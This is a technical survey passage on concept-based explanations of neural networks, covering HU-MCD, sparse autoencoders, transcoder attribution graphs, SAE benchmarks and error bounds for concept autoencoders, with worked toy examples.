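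The comparison did not include ICE or CRAFT. In the earlier study, people did slightly better with ICE's NMF concepts for a ResNet50, so HU-MCD's concepts may not be easier to recognise than ICE's. However, results can vary widely between studies. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), 58 people did a similar task and were right 58.47% of the time with ACE, about 16 percentage points more than in the HU-MCD study.

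### Removing concepts and putting them back

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether HU-MCD ranks concepts correctly by masking concepts (deletion) or restoring them (insertion) in order of importance on 500 pictures. HU-MCD did best in both tests, although its lead over MCD was smaller for insertion. ACE did little better than a random order at insertion. Replacing layer masking with grey filling made HU-MCD's results worse, whether or not the segments were also enlarged as in ACE.

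These tests check the order of the contributions, not their sizes, so they can't show whether the contributions add up to the picture's score. They also cover only concepts that appear in at least 75% of the pictures, so they would not test a shortcut that the network uses for a few pictures.

Vielhaben and colleagues avoided the insertion test because a mostly empty picture is very different from the images the network was trained on. Layer masking reduces this problem but may not remove it. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that the shape of a mask can reveal what it hides, for example when the hole is shaped like a dog. HU-MCD's strip of context may also let through a little of what the mask should hide. Such leaks would make accuracy fall too slowly in the deletion test and could make it rise too quickly in the insertion test.

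### Readable concepts or the network's own

Grobrügge and colleagues treat recognisable concepts as a goal of the method. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that pushing concepts to look familiar can make a network seem easier to understand than it is, because explaining a finished network doesn't change how it works. Networks designed to predict through named concepts are different, because requiring familiar concepts changes the network itself. Vielhaben and colleagues accept that their concepts may confuse non-experts, since networks probably don't rely only on features that people use.

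HU-MCD favours recognisable concepts when it chooses the candidates, which must be regions that SAM outlines. It then groups these segments by the classifier's activations. Grobrügge and colleagues list incoherent groups as a limitation and suggest that some arise because similarity in the network's activations differs from similarity as people judge it. Such a group could be the most useful result for someone auditing the network, because it would show that the network responds similarly to things people consider unrelated.

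Segments can reveal a shortcut if the shortcut is an object. For "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept of human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs. But the blur that a network associated with Windsor ties and the faint watermark across the carton pictures have no outline for SAM to find. Their effects could end up in the residual or mixed into other concepts. Between 21% and 35% of the squared length of HU-MCD's class weights lies in the residual. In the deletion and insertion tests, the researchers left out segments that mainly matched the residual, on the assumption that they carry little meaning. Reporting the residual's contribution for whole pictures would better show what the readable concepts miss.

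ConEx relies on human ideas even more. The language model GPT-4o proposes concepts for each class, such as "yellow beak" for hornbills, and a segmentation model looks for them in the pictures. In the matching study by Elisha and colleagues, people were right 72.13% of the time with ConEx and 34.32% with MCD. The study did not include HU-MCD.

Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts aligned with human ideas help explanations reflect meaningful features and not background artefacts. But if the network does rely on the background, a faithful explanation should show that. A list of typical hornbill features could easily omit the background. ConEx scores a concept by how much the class probability falls when the concept is masked. These scores don't have to add up to the prediction, so there is no residual that would reveal the omission.

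Concepts that people can name are not always less faithful, though. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tests explanations of medical images by masking the evidence for a concept and measuring how the concept's response changes. Explanations guided by a segmentation model were better for lesions in several datasets, while those from a model that links images and text were more consistent for blood vessels. These results support checking each concept separately, although a change in a concept's response doesn't show that the concept affects the final diagnosis.

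### Explaining a deepfake detector

Outlined objects are of limited use when the evidence is a subtle fault in an object. A detector of deepfakes, pictures in which software has replaced or altered a face, may respond to a flaw in a nose that looks normal to people, and outlining the nose doesn't describe the flaw. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) therefore looks for concepts in a detector's activations first and names them afterwards. It uses 16 concepts to describe one of the later layers of a detector based on the Xception network.

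*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) introduces a method that gives each concept two directions. The network adds the concept to the activation along the encoding direction s, and the activation's inner product with the decoding direction w measures how much of the concept is present. The two directions differ because the activation may also contain other information along directions that aren't perpendicular to s. Suppose the concept is added along s = (1, 0) and unrelated information along d = (1, 1). An activation with 3 units of the concept and 2 of the unrelated information is 3s + 2d = (5, 2). Its inner product with s is 5, which is too high because it includes the 2 units of unrelated information. The decoding direction w = (1, −1) is perpendicular to d, so its inner product with the activation is 3,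 the correct amount.

Doumanoglou and colleagues find the decoding directions by grouping activations that point the same way, with each region of a picture belonging to only a few groups. They estimate each encoding direction from how the activations vary with the value its decoding direction reads out. They also use the network's later layers to guide the search, adjusting both sets of directions so that the network's prediction is uncertain when it is uncertain whether the concepts are present.

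Vanian and colleagues then write the activation at each location as

a = a₀ + u₁s₁ + … + u₁₆s₁₆.

The base component a₀ is a neutral point at which every concept is exactly on the threshold between present and absent. The coefficient uᵢ measures how far the activation departs from this point along concept i. A concept's contribution to the class score is the product of a global coefficient, which relates its encoding direction to the class, and a local value read out with its decoding direction. One set of directions therefore serves both kinds of explanation. The contributions explain the difference from a baseline:

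class score − baseline score = concept contributions + unexplained residual.

The residual here is part of the score, whereas MCD's is part of the activation. The sum is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts don't explain, so a small residual would make the explanation informative. The residual may include interactions between concepts as well as missing concepts, because further layers follow the one that Vanian and colleagues split.

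Vanian and colleagues tested the concepts by combining the base component of one picture with the coefficients of another. The detector's prediction for the combination matched its prediction for the second picture 87.34% of the time. About 78% of the pictures are fake, so two pictures drawn at random would have the same label roughly 66% of the time. They also corrected the detector's predictions for 99.8% of misclassified pictures by adding or removing selected concepts. This shows that the directions can control the prediction, but not that the detector's original errors came from those concepts.

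The concepts' names are less certain than their effects. Vanian and colleagues named each concept based on its overlap with parts of the face, its effect on the prediction and the five pictures with the strongest activations. The concept they call "fake forehead" overlapped most with hair, was present in almost every picture, real or fake, and had a negligible effect on the score. Vanian and colleagues did not test whether other people would choose the same names.

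Other concepts are more informative. "Fake nose" appeared in 91% of test pictures made with a forgery method called DeepFakes and in 1% of real ones. But it appeared in just 3% of those made with NeuralTextures, another forgery method, and none of the 16 concepts differed in frequency between these forgeries and real pictures by more than 18 percentage points. Either the detector misses many of these forgeries, or it recognises them by the strength of the concepts or by something the concepts don't cover. Comparing the residuals of the NeuralTextures forgeries it detects with those of real pictures would help to tell these possibilities apart.

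## Sparse features in large models: one dictionary, many input-specific explanations

HU-MCD finds at most about 20 concepts for each class of image. A language model predicts the next token of a text on any subject, so a short list of concepts per class can't describe it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, called features, and describes each activation with only a few of them. All inputs share the dictionary, but which features are used and how strongly depends on the input.

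### Encoder, coefficients and error

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model, which stays unchanged. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, the encoder computes a coefficient for each feature:

uᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·a + βᵢ).

Here a is the activation, eᵢ and βᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then multiplies each coefficient by the feature's direction dᵢ, which has length one, and adds a bias b:

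â = Σ uᵢdᵢ + b.

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ uᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second makes most coefficients zero. As in NMF, the coefficients are never negative. But an SAE's directions can have negative entries, and its encoder computes the coefficients of a new input in one step.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so an exact description needs an error term ε:

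a = Σ uᵢdᵢ + b + ε.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) keep this error term in their explanations. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, have 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, but the error still accounts for 1–15% of the activations' variance.

The toy classifier shows why the error matters. The first zebra photograph has the activation (5, 5, 3), the zebra weights are (0.4, 2.2, 0), and the classifier's bias is −4, so the score is 9. Suppose an SAE has features for stripes, brown and grass, with encoder biases of −1, −2 and −0.5 and a decoder bias of (1, 0, 0.5). The photograph's stripes value of 7 becomes a coefficient of 6, its brown value of 1 becomes zero, and its grass value of 3 becomes 2.5.

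| Part | Vector | Contribution to the zebra score |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes (coefficient 6) | (3.6, 4.8, 0) | 12 |
| Brown (coefficient 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Grass (coefficient 2.5) | (0, 0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Decoder bias | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Error | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 0.6 |
| Sum | (5, 5, 3) | 13 |

With the error included, the contributions add up to 13, and subtracting 4 gives the correct score of 9. Without it, the score would be 8.4. Kůr and colleagues bound this gap of 0.6 using the size of the reconstruction error. The error has only 0.3% of the activation's squared length but provides 5% of the total contribution, because it happens to point in a direction that matters to the classifier. Brown lowers the zebra score by 1, but its coefficient is zero, so its effect is hidden in the error, mixed with part of the effect of stripes.

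### Reading a feature

To find out what a feature means, researchers run a large dataset through the model and look at the texts in which the feature is most active. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) also samples texts from lower levels of activation and lists the output tokens that the feature's direction makes more or less likely. This gives a global explanation of the feature. For example, one feature for the language model Gemma 2 fires at the end of plural subjects. On a single prompt, a feature also has a coefficient and an effect on the output, and these can differ greatly from their typical values.

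Interpreting a feature from text examples can mislead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. From ordinary text, they thought that one feature represented a sum ending in 5. Addition allows a more complete check than most concepts do. When they plotted the feature's activity over all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 53.

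### A replacement for the model's neurons

An SAE describes the state of a model at one layer but not how the model computes the next state. In a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately using neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these features produces a replacement model whose steps people can try to interpret.

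The replacement only approximates the original model. With 10 million features for an 18-layer research model, its top prediction for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original predicted correctly with confidence below 80%, so the test was moderately difficult. Small errors can also build up, because errors at one layer change the inputs to the next.

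### Freezing one prompt

To explain a particular prediction, Ameisen and colleagues adapt the replacement model to the prompt in three ways:

- They add the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction as a constant, called an error node.
- They fix the attention pattern, which determines how much information each token receives from each earlier token.
- They fix the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them at a steady scale.

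The adapted model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Its features affect each other linearly, apart from the threshold that each must pass to become active. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on an earlier token. An attention head passes half of that signal to the last token, where it enters another feature with a weight of 0.6. The first feature then adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the second. If attention could change along with the features, this contribution would be a product of two changing quantities, with no unique way to divide it between them.

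The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

Aₛₜ = uₛ × wₛₜ,

where uₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ combines all the fixed paths between the two features. In the example, wₛₜ is 0.3. On another prompt, the attention head might pass on only a tenth of the signal, and wₛₜ would fall to 0.06. The effects of all earlier features, tokens and error nodes add up exactly to the target's input before its threshold.

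An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and their effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output.

Freezing attention can leave the most interesting step out of the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active after the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified this option as correct, because that step acted through the attention pattern. Hanna and colleagues point to later work that addresses this problem by adding SAEs for attention layers or the residual stream.

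### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place. These activate features for writing "DAG", which raise the score of that token. Other features represent being inside an acronym. "National" has little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention.

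Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts or capitalisations. Only the first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers grouped them by hand into one node. To test the graph, they reversed the sign of each group's activations in the original model. Reversing a word's features suppressed the features for its first letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the features for writing "DA".

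For a similar prompt, about the "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues report how much a graph covers at different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than from error nodes or nodes removed for simplicity. Inputs to more influential nodes count for more. The calculation uses absolute values, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph accounts for 70% of the output's score. For example, if two features add 5 and −4 to a node and an error node adds 1, the error provides 10% of the total in absolute terms but half of the node's actual input of 2.

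A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that traces back through the graph from the output to the prompt without passing through an error. If every node on a three-step path gets 90% of its input from known sources, only 0.9³, or 73%, of the influence meets this standard. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61.

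The replacement can match the original's output without working in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn over 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. Some of the agreement is also almost automatic, because the intervention reuses the directions from which the researchers calculated the direct effects. Effects that pass through several features, and changes in the final output, are better tests.

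Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph contained features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". However, they picked their published examples from the successes, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

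### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph is local because its activations, error nodes and attention pattern all come from one prompt. But part of the connection between two features is the same for every prompt, because the source feature writes to the residual stream in fixed directions and the target feature reads from it in a fixed direction. The virtual weight, Vₛₜ, is the inner product of the target's encoder direction with the sum of the source's decoder directions in the layers between them. Like the class weights in MCD, it requires no further data once the features have been learned.

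Virtual weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions. Most pairs of features therefore have a nonzero weight, even if they are never active together and the connection never affects the model. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In about 150 million tokens of text, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together in rarer text, but the size of a weight alone is a poor guide to its importance.

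To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ × E[uₛuₜ] / E[uₜ].

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is the average over a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. The following invented numbers show what the correction does:

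| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with the target | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Barely connected but very active | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Always silences the target | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is interference, and the correction removes it. For a feature that leads the model to name a game, the corrected list contained many more related features than the original. But the correction also makes the negligible connection in the third row look important and removes the real inhibition in the last row. Its results depend on the dataset as well as the weights, and it ignores connections through attention.

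Another solution is to study a narrow task, which excludes most of the irrelevant features without changing the weights. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions, most of the remaining virtual weights made sense without the correction. For example, features for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, fed into features for sums with the matching final digit.

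### Averaging effects over a dataset

Marks and colleagues start from a dataset instead of a single prompt. In one experiment, they study how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, using pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model processes the first input with that feature set to its value on the second.

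Calculating this exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so they estimate it as

effect ≈ slope of m × (value in sentence 2 − value in sentence 1).

If a feature's activation rises from 0 to 5 and the slope of m with respect to that feature is 0.6, the estimated effect is 3. For greater accuracy, they average the slope over ten points between the two values, as in integrated gradients. They then average the effects over all the pairs and keep the features and error terms with the largest averages. These and the strongest connections between them form a sparse feature circuit.

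To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculate

(m of the circuit − m of an empty circuit) / (m of the whole model − m of an empty circuit).

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. This comparison is biased towards the features because some of the nodes are SAE errors, and each error is an entire vector that nobody can interpret. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A circuit that people can read may also explain much less. The 86-node circuit that the researchers annotated for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" had a faithfulness of 0.21.

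The circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. On a balanced set that included male nurses and female professors, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as the 93.0% reached by a classifier trained on balanced data. They needed only one explanation of the whole classifier to correct it, rather than a separate graph for each biography.

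Averaging can also merge different mechanisms, as it merged the typical forms of espresso pictures. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped texts in which Pythia-70M made similar predictions. The circuit for one group, in which the next word was "to", contained two mechanisms, although the group had seemed to involve only one. One mechanism was for words that can take an infinitive, and the other was for "to" after the object of a verb or preposition. An average over the group doesn't show which mechanism the model used for a particular text.

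Position in the text causes a similar problem. When sentences don't follow a template, Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all tokens before averaging. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead labels parts of each text by their role, such as the subject, so that effects at corresponding positions can be compared across texts of different lengths.

Later software by Hanna and colleagues produces attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They use transcoders because these give more accurate connections than SAE circuits do. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from five organisations. Other researchers try to avoid learned dictionaries. Arora and colleagues build circuits from single neurons, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) changes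 the model itself by making most of its weights zero.

### Whether better scores mean better features

Developers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for each activation could reconstruct every activation perfectly using a single active feature, but would explain nothing.

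The SAEBench benchmark evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight measures, including whether a few features are enough to detect a concept and whether changing one fact leaves related facts intact. In tests of more than 200 SAEs of seven types, better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller dictionaries nested inside the main one, reconstructed slightly less accurately than other types but did best on five of the eight measures. On several tasks, simpler methods outperformed all the SAEs.

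One of the measures, feature absorption, matters especially for explanations meant to be both global and local. A feature might fire on 95% of the words that start with S but not on "snake", because a more specific snake feature already includes that information and leaving out the general feature makes the description sparser. The general feature's strongest examples would still suggest the label "starts with S", but its coefficient for "snake" would be zero, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

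A concept can also split into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the features more specific. Averaging over prompts would divide the concept's contribution among features that look unrelated in a list.

The benchmark's measures have problems too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which he had helped to create. He concludes that researchers should stop using two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. When these tests switched off 500 features, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. Both were among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the evidence for these SAEs now comes mainly from the other three.

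Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each, with different random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other measures tests whether a few features can detect concepts across 113 datasets. A small lead on one benchmark score is therefore weak evidence for a new design.

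### Features with several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that features split partly because each one has only one direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order. Suppose a concept can take any position on a circle, and an SAE can use only one direction at a time. To keep the error within 10% of the radius, each direction can cover at most about 5.7° on either side, so the SAE needs 16 directions, even if coefficients can be negative. For an error of 1%, it needs 158. If two directions could be active together, two would be enough for exact reconstruction.

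The usual sparsity penalty encourages splitting even when the right directions are available. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), describing the activation (3, 4) exactly takes coefficients of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies in the same plane, reduces the penalty to 5 because a single coefficient of 5 is enough. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for activations spread evenly around a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the average training loss if the penalty isn't too large. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

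Their alternative, SASA, gives each concept a subspace, as MCD does. It divides the dictionary into groups of directions and activates whole groups, so using several directions within a group adds no extra penalty. Another penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. They compared this dictionary with three SAEs that had the same numbers of directions and active coefficients.

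| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption for ten families of concepts | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, colours and countries. For the fourth row, the researchers chose one SASA group or up to six SAE features that detect a family, and tested whether their values reveal which member of it a text mentions, such as which weekday. The group represents the same concept across all inputs, while its six coefficients describe the particular case. However, a group that represents many related things is harder to summarise in a sentence, which may explain the lower score in the last row.

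Dalili and Mahdavi also changed the groups for months and weekdays in Mistral-7B. On prompts that call for a month, removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing other groups left it above 84%. The weekday group had a similar effect on weekdays. The model therefore uses information in these subspaces, but it can also get the month from elsewhere, since the probability only fell to 40.9%. Adding a month vector to prompts that call for something else raised the probability of a month from 5.6% to 34.6%, and doubling the vector raised it to 78.7%. The direction can therefore control the output, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on it to that extent. The same limit applies to the feature for unknown names in Gemma 2.

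### One dictionary for several models

A dictionary can also be global in a wider sense if several models share it. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) developed GB-SAE to learn such a dictionary and tested it mainly on the image models ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. Fixed random projections first give the models' activations the same number of dimensions. A common encoder then computes the coefficients, and a learned gate divides each one between a shared dictionary and a dictionary private to the model it came from. Training also encourages the three models to activate the same shared features for the same picture.

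The two dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance in the activations, and the shared one alone explained 54%. An ordinary SAE trained on one model explained 71%, so sharing a dictionary reduces the variance explained.

To test whether the shared features matter for predictions, Zhu and Luo trained a linear classifier on each model's projected activations and then ran it on the reconstructed activations. For each picture, they ranked the features by their contribution to the score of the correct class. When they kept only the top ten shared features, the classifier predicted the same class as it did from the full reconstruction for 62–88% of pictures, depending on the model. When they removed those ten instead, the predictions matched for 26–48% of pictures.

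A few features from a large shared dictionary are often enough to explain one picture, and the top ten features can differ between pictures. But the percentages measure agreement with the classifier's predictions from the reconstruction, which leaves out 40% of the variance, not with its predictions from the original activations. The researchers also added the classifier themselves, so the percentages don't show how the image models use these features in their own computations.

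Zhu and Luo also tried the shared dictionary on CLIP, which they had not used to train it. They first trained a linear adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared features then explained about half of the variance in CLIP's activations, and both dictionaries together explained 83%.

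## What the methods share, and what their sums guarantee

A figure such as the 83% for CLIP measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but people usually read an explanation to understand a prediction. Whether an explanation's numbers account for the prediction depends on what they add up to and where the method puts the part that no concept covers.

| Method | A concept is | For one input | For a class or dataset | What adds up | Residual |
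|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, ICS | A direction fitted to the user's examples | ICS: share of a change in probability | TCAV: share of pictures with a positive slope; ICS: average score | ICS over a full orthonormal basis gives the whole change | Lies in unnamed directions |
| ConceptSHAP | A direction, usually found in training | Presence in each region | Share of a completeness score | Shares give the completeness of the set | Appears only as missing accuracy |
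| CRP | A channel | Relevance and heatmap | Reference pictures, prototypes | Relevances give the class score, apart from biases and modified rules | None, as every channel counts |
| ICE, CRAFT | A non-negative direction | Coefficient; in ICE, also a contribution | Average contribution, TCAV score or Sobol index | ICE: contributions and bias give the reconstructed score | Left out |
| MCD | A subspace | Contribution, maps | Length of its part of the weights | All parts and the bias give the class score | A separate part |
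| HU-MCD | A subspace built from segments | Contribution in each segment | As in MCD | Parts and bias give each segment's own score | A separate part |
| Sparse autoencoders | A learned direction | Coefficient, effect on this input | Averaged effects, virtual weights | Effects and error terms give the score, if the rest is linear or frozen | An error term |

### Encoder, decoder and reconstructed model

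Kůr and colleagues describe most of these methods as a concept autoencoder. An encoder E turns an activation into concept values, and a decoder D turns the values back into an activation. Passing this second activation to the network's unchanged head g gives a reconstructed model:

f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x)))).

In ICE, the encoder finds the non-negative coefficients and the decoder multiplies them by the directions. MCD's encoder splits the activation into parts, and its decoder adds them up again. ACE also fits if we treat assigning each activation to the nearest cluster as encoding and returning that cluster's average as decoding. With CRP's channels, the encoder and decoder both leave the activation unchanged. TCAV has no decoder, so the guarantees below don't cover it. The map r in the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues is a decoder, but they train it to recover labels rather than activations.

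Three errors measure what a set of concepts loses. Each is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference over all inputs.

- The reconstruction error, RE, compares the original activations with the decoded ones.
- The fidelity error, FE, compares the outputs of the original model with those of the reconstructed model.
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the lowest error that any function of the concept values could reach in predicting the original outputs.

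### Why a good reconstruction limits the other errors

Suppose the head can't magnify differences by more than a factor L, so that |g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L|z − z′| for any two activations. This factor is called a Lipschitz constant. For a single class score w·z + b, it is the length of w. The two guarantees then follow quickly:

1. Let z be the activation of an input and z′ its reconstruction. The outputs of the two models differ by at most L|z − z′|.
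2. Squaring, averaging over the inputs and taking the root gives FE ≤ L × RE.
3. Decoding the concept values and applying g is one of the functions that MCE allows. The best function can't do worse than this one, so MCE ≤ FE.

Together, MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

The two zebra photographs A and B from the ICE example show how much the three quantities can differ. The reconstruction errors in their average activations were (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), each with length 1.41. The zebra weights have length 2.24, so the bound is their product, 3.16. The actual scores were 7.2 and 10.8, while the reconstruction gave 9 for both, so the fidelity error is 1.8.

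The model completeness error (MCE) is zero because the average grass coefficients were 3 and 1, and the formula 12.6 − 1.8 × grass returns exactly 7.2 and 10.8. Yet the network gives grass no weight. In any finite set of pictures, MCE is zero if every picture has different concept values, because some function can look up the right output for each. A low MCE is informative only if researchers fit the function on some pictures and test it on others.

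For MCD, weight completeness gives a sharper limit. If an analyst drops the residual a⊥, the class score changes by w·a⊥. Because a⊥ is perpendicular to every concept, only the residual part of the weights, w⊥, affects this product:

|w·a⊥| = |w⊥·a⊥| ≤ |w⊥||a⊥| = √(1 − η) × |w| × |a⊥|.

The bound is 29% lower than the general one at η = 0.5, and 67% lower at η = 0.89, the value Vielhaben and colleagues found for beach wagons in ResNet50. Weight completeness therefore limits what the residual can contribute, but the limit is proportional to the residual's length, which η doesn't measure.

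### From concept values to contributions

Contributions calculated from the decoded activation explain f_A, the reconstructed model. To see how well they explain f, let the baseline b be the output when all concept values are zero, and add up the baseline and the contributions φᵢ:

f_φ(x) = b + Σ φᵢ(x).

The attribution error, ATE, is the root mean square difference between f and f_φ. The additivity error, ADD, is the same difference between f_A and f_φ. Going from f to f_φ by way of f_A can't be shorter than going directly, and root mean square differences obey this triangle inequality as ordinary distances do. Hence

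ATE ≤ FE + ADD.

Kůr and colleagues consider three ways of calculating a concept's contribution. Insertion starts from zero and measures the effect of adding one concept, while occlusion starts from all the concepts and measures the effect of removing one. Gradient-times-input multiplies a concept's value by the slope of the output with respect to that concept.

If γ, the decoder followed by the head, is affine (linear plus a constant), then γ(v) = b + Σ αᵢvᵢ. Insertion gives (b + αᵢvᵢ) − b. In occlusion, the terms for all other concepts cancel, and the slope in the third rule is αᵢ everywhere. All three rules therefore give αᵢvᵢ, and the additivity error is zero. This holds however nonlinear the encoder is, so it covers NMF and sparse autoencoders before a linear head.

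Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives αᵢvᵢ. Fel and colleagues derive half this value in an appendix because of a differentiation error. The error doesn't change their ranking of concepts, but the halved contributions would not add up to the score.

The rules can disagree when γ is nonlinear. Suppose γ is zero until the sum of two concept values exceeds 4, then rises by 1 for each further unit. If both values are 3, the output is 2.

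| Rule | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient-times-input | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither concept reaches the threshold alone, so insertion attributes nothing to either, while occlusion attributes the full output to each. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by construction, meaning its attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Using it would remove the additivity error for the reconstructed model, but not the fidelity error.

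For heads whose slopes change gradually, Kůr and colleagues also limit the additivity error of the first three rules. If moving a distance d in the space of concept values changes the slopes by at most Md, then

ADD ≤ M × √(average of |v|⁴).

For a single input, the bound is M|v|². Half of it allows for the curvature of γ between zero and the full set of concept values, and the other half for the curvature along the separate concepts. The earlier head that multiplied two concept values has M = 1. With values of 2 and 3, the bound is 4 + 9 = 13, while the sum from each of the three rules is off by 6.

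### How tight the bounds are in a ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues tested these bounds on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They used 25,000 pictures, half to fit the concepts and half to measure the errors, and repeated everything with three random seeds. They fitted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with k-means, PCA, NMF, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. They split the network either just before or just after it averages the 7 × 7 grid of activations, which leaves an affine head in both cases.

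The fidelity error was 25–27% of its bound after averaging and 9–11% before. These percentages hardly depended on the method or the number of concepts. L allows for an error in the direction to which the class scores are most sensitive, but the real errors were spread over many directions, which accounts for a factor of about 0.26. Before averaging, errors in different regions also partly cancelled, which accounts for a further factor of about 0.38. The same happens with photographs A and B, where measuring the errors region by region raises the bound from 3.16 to 4.47 while the fidelity error stays at 1.8.

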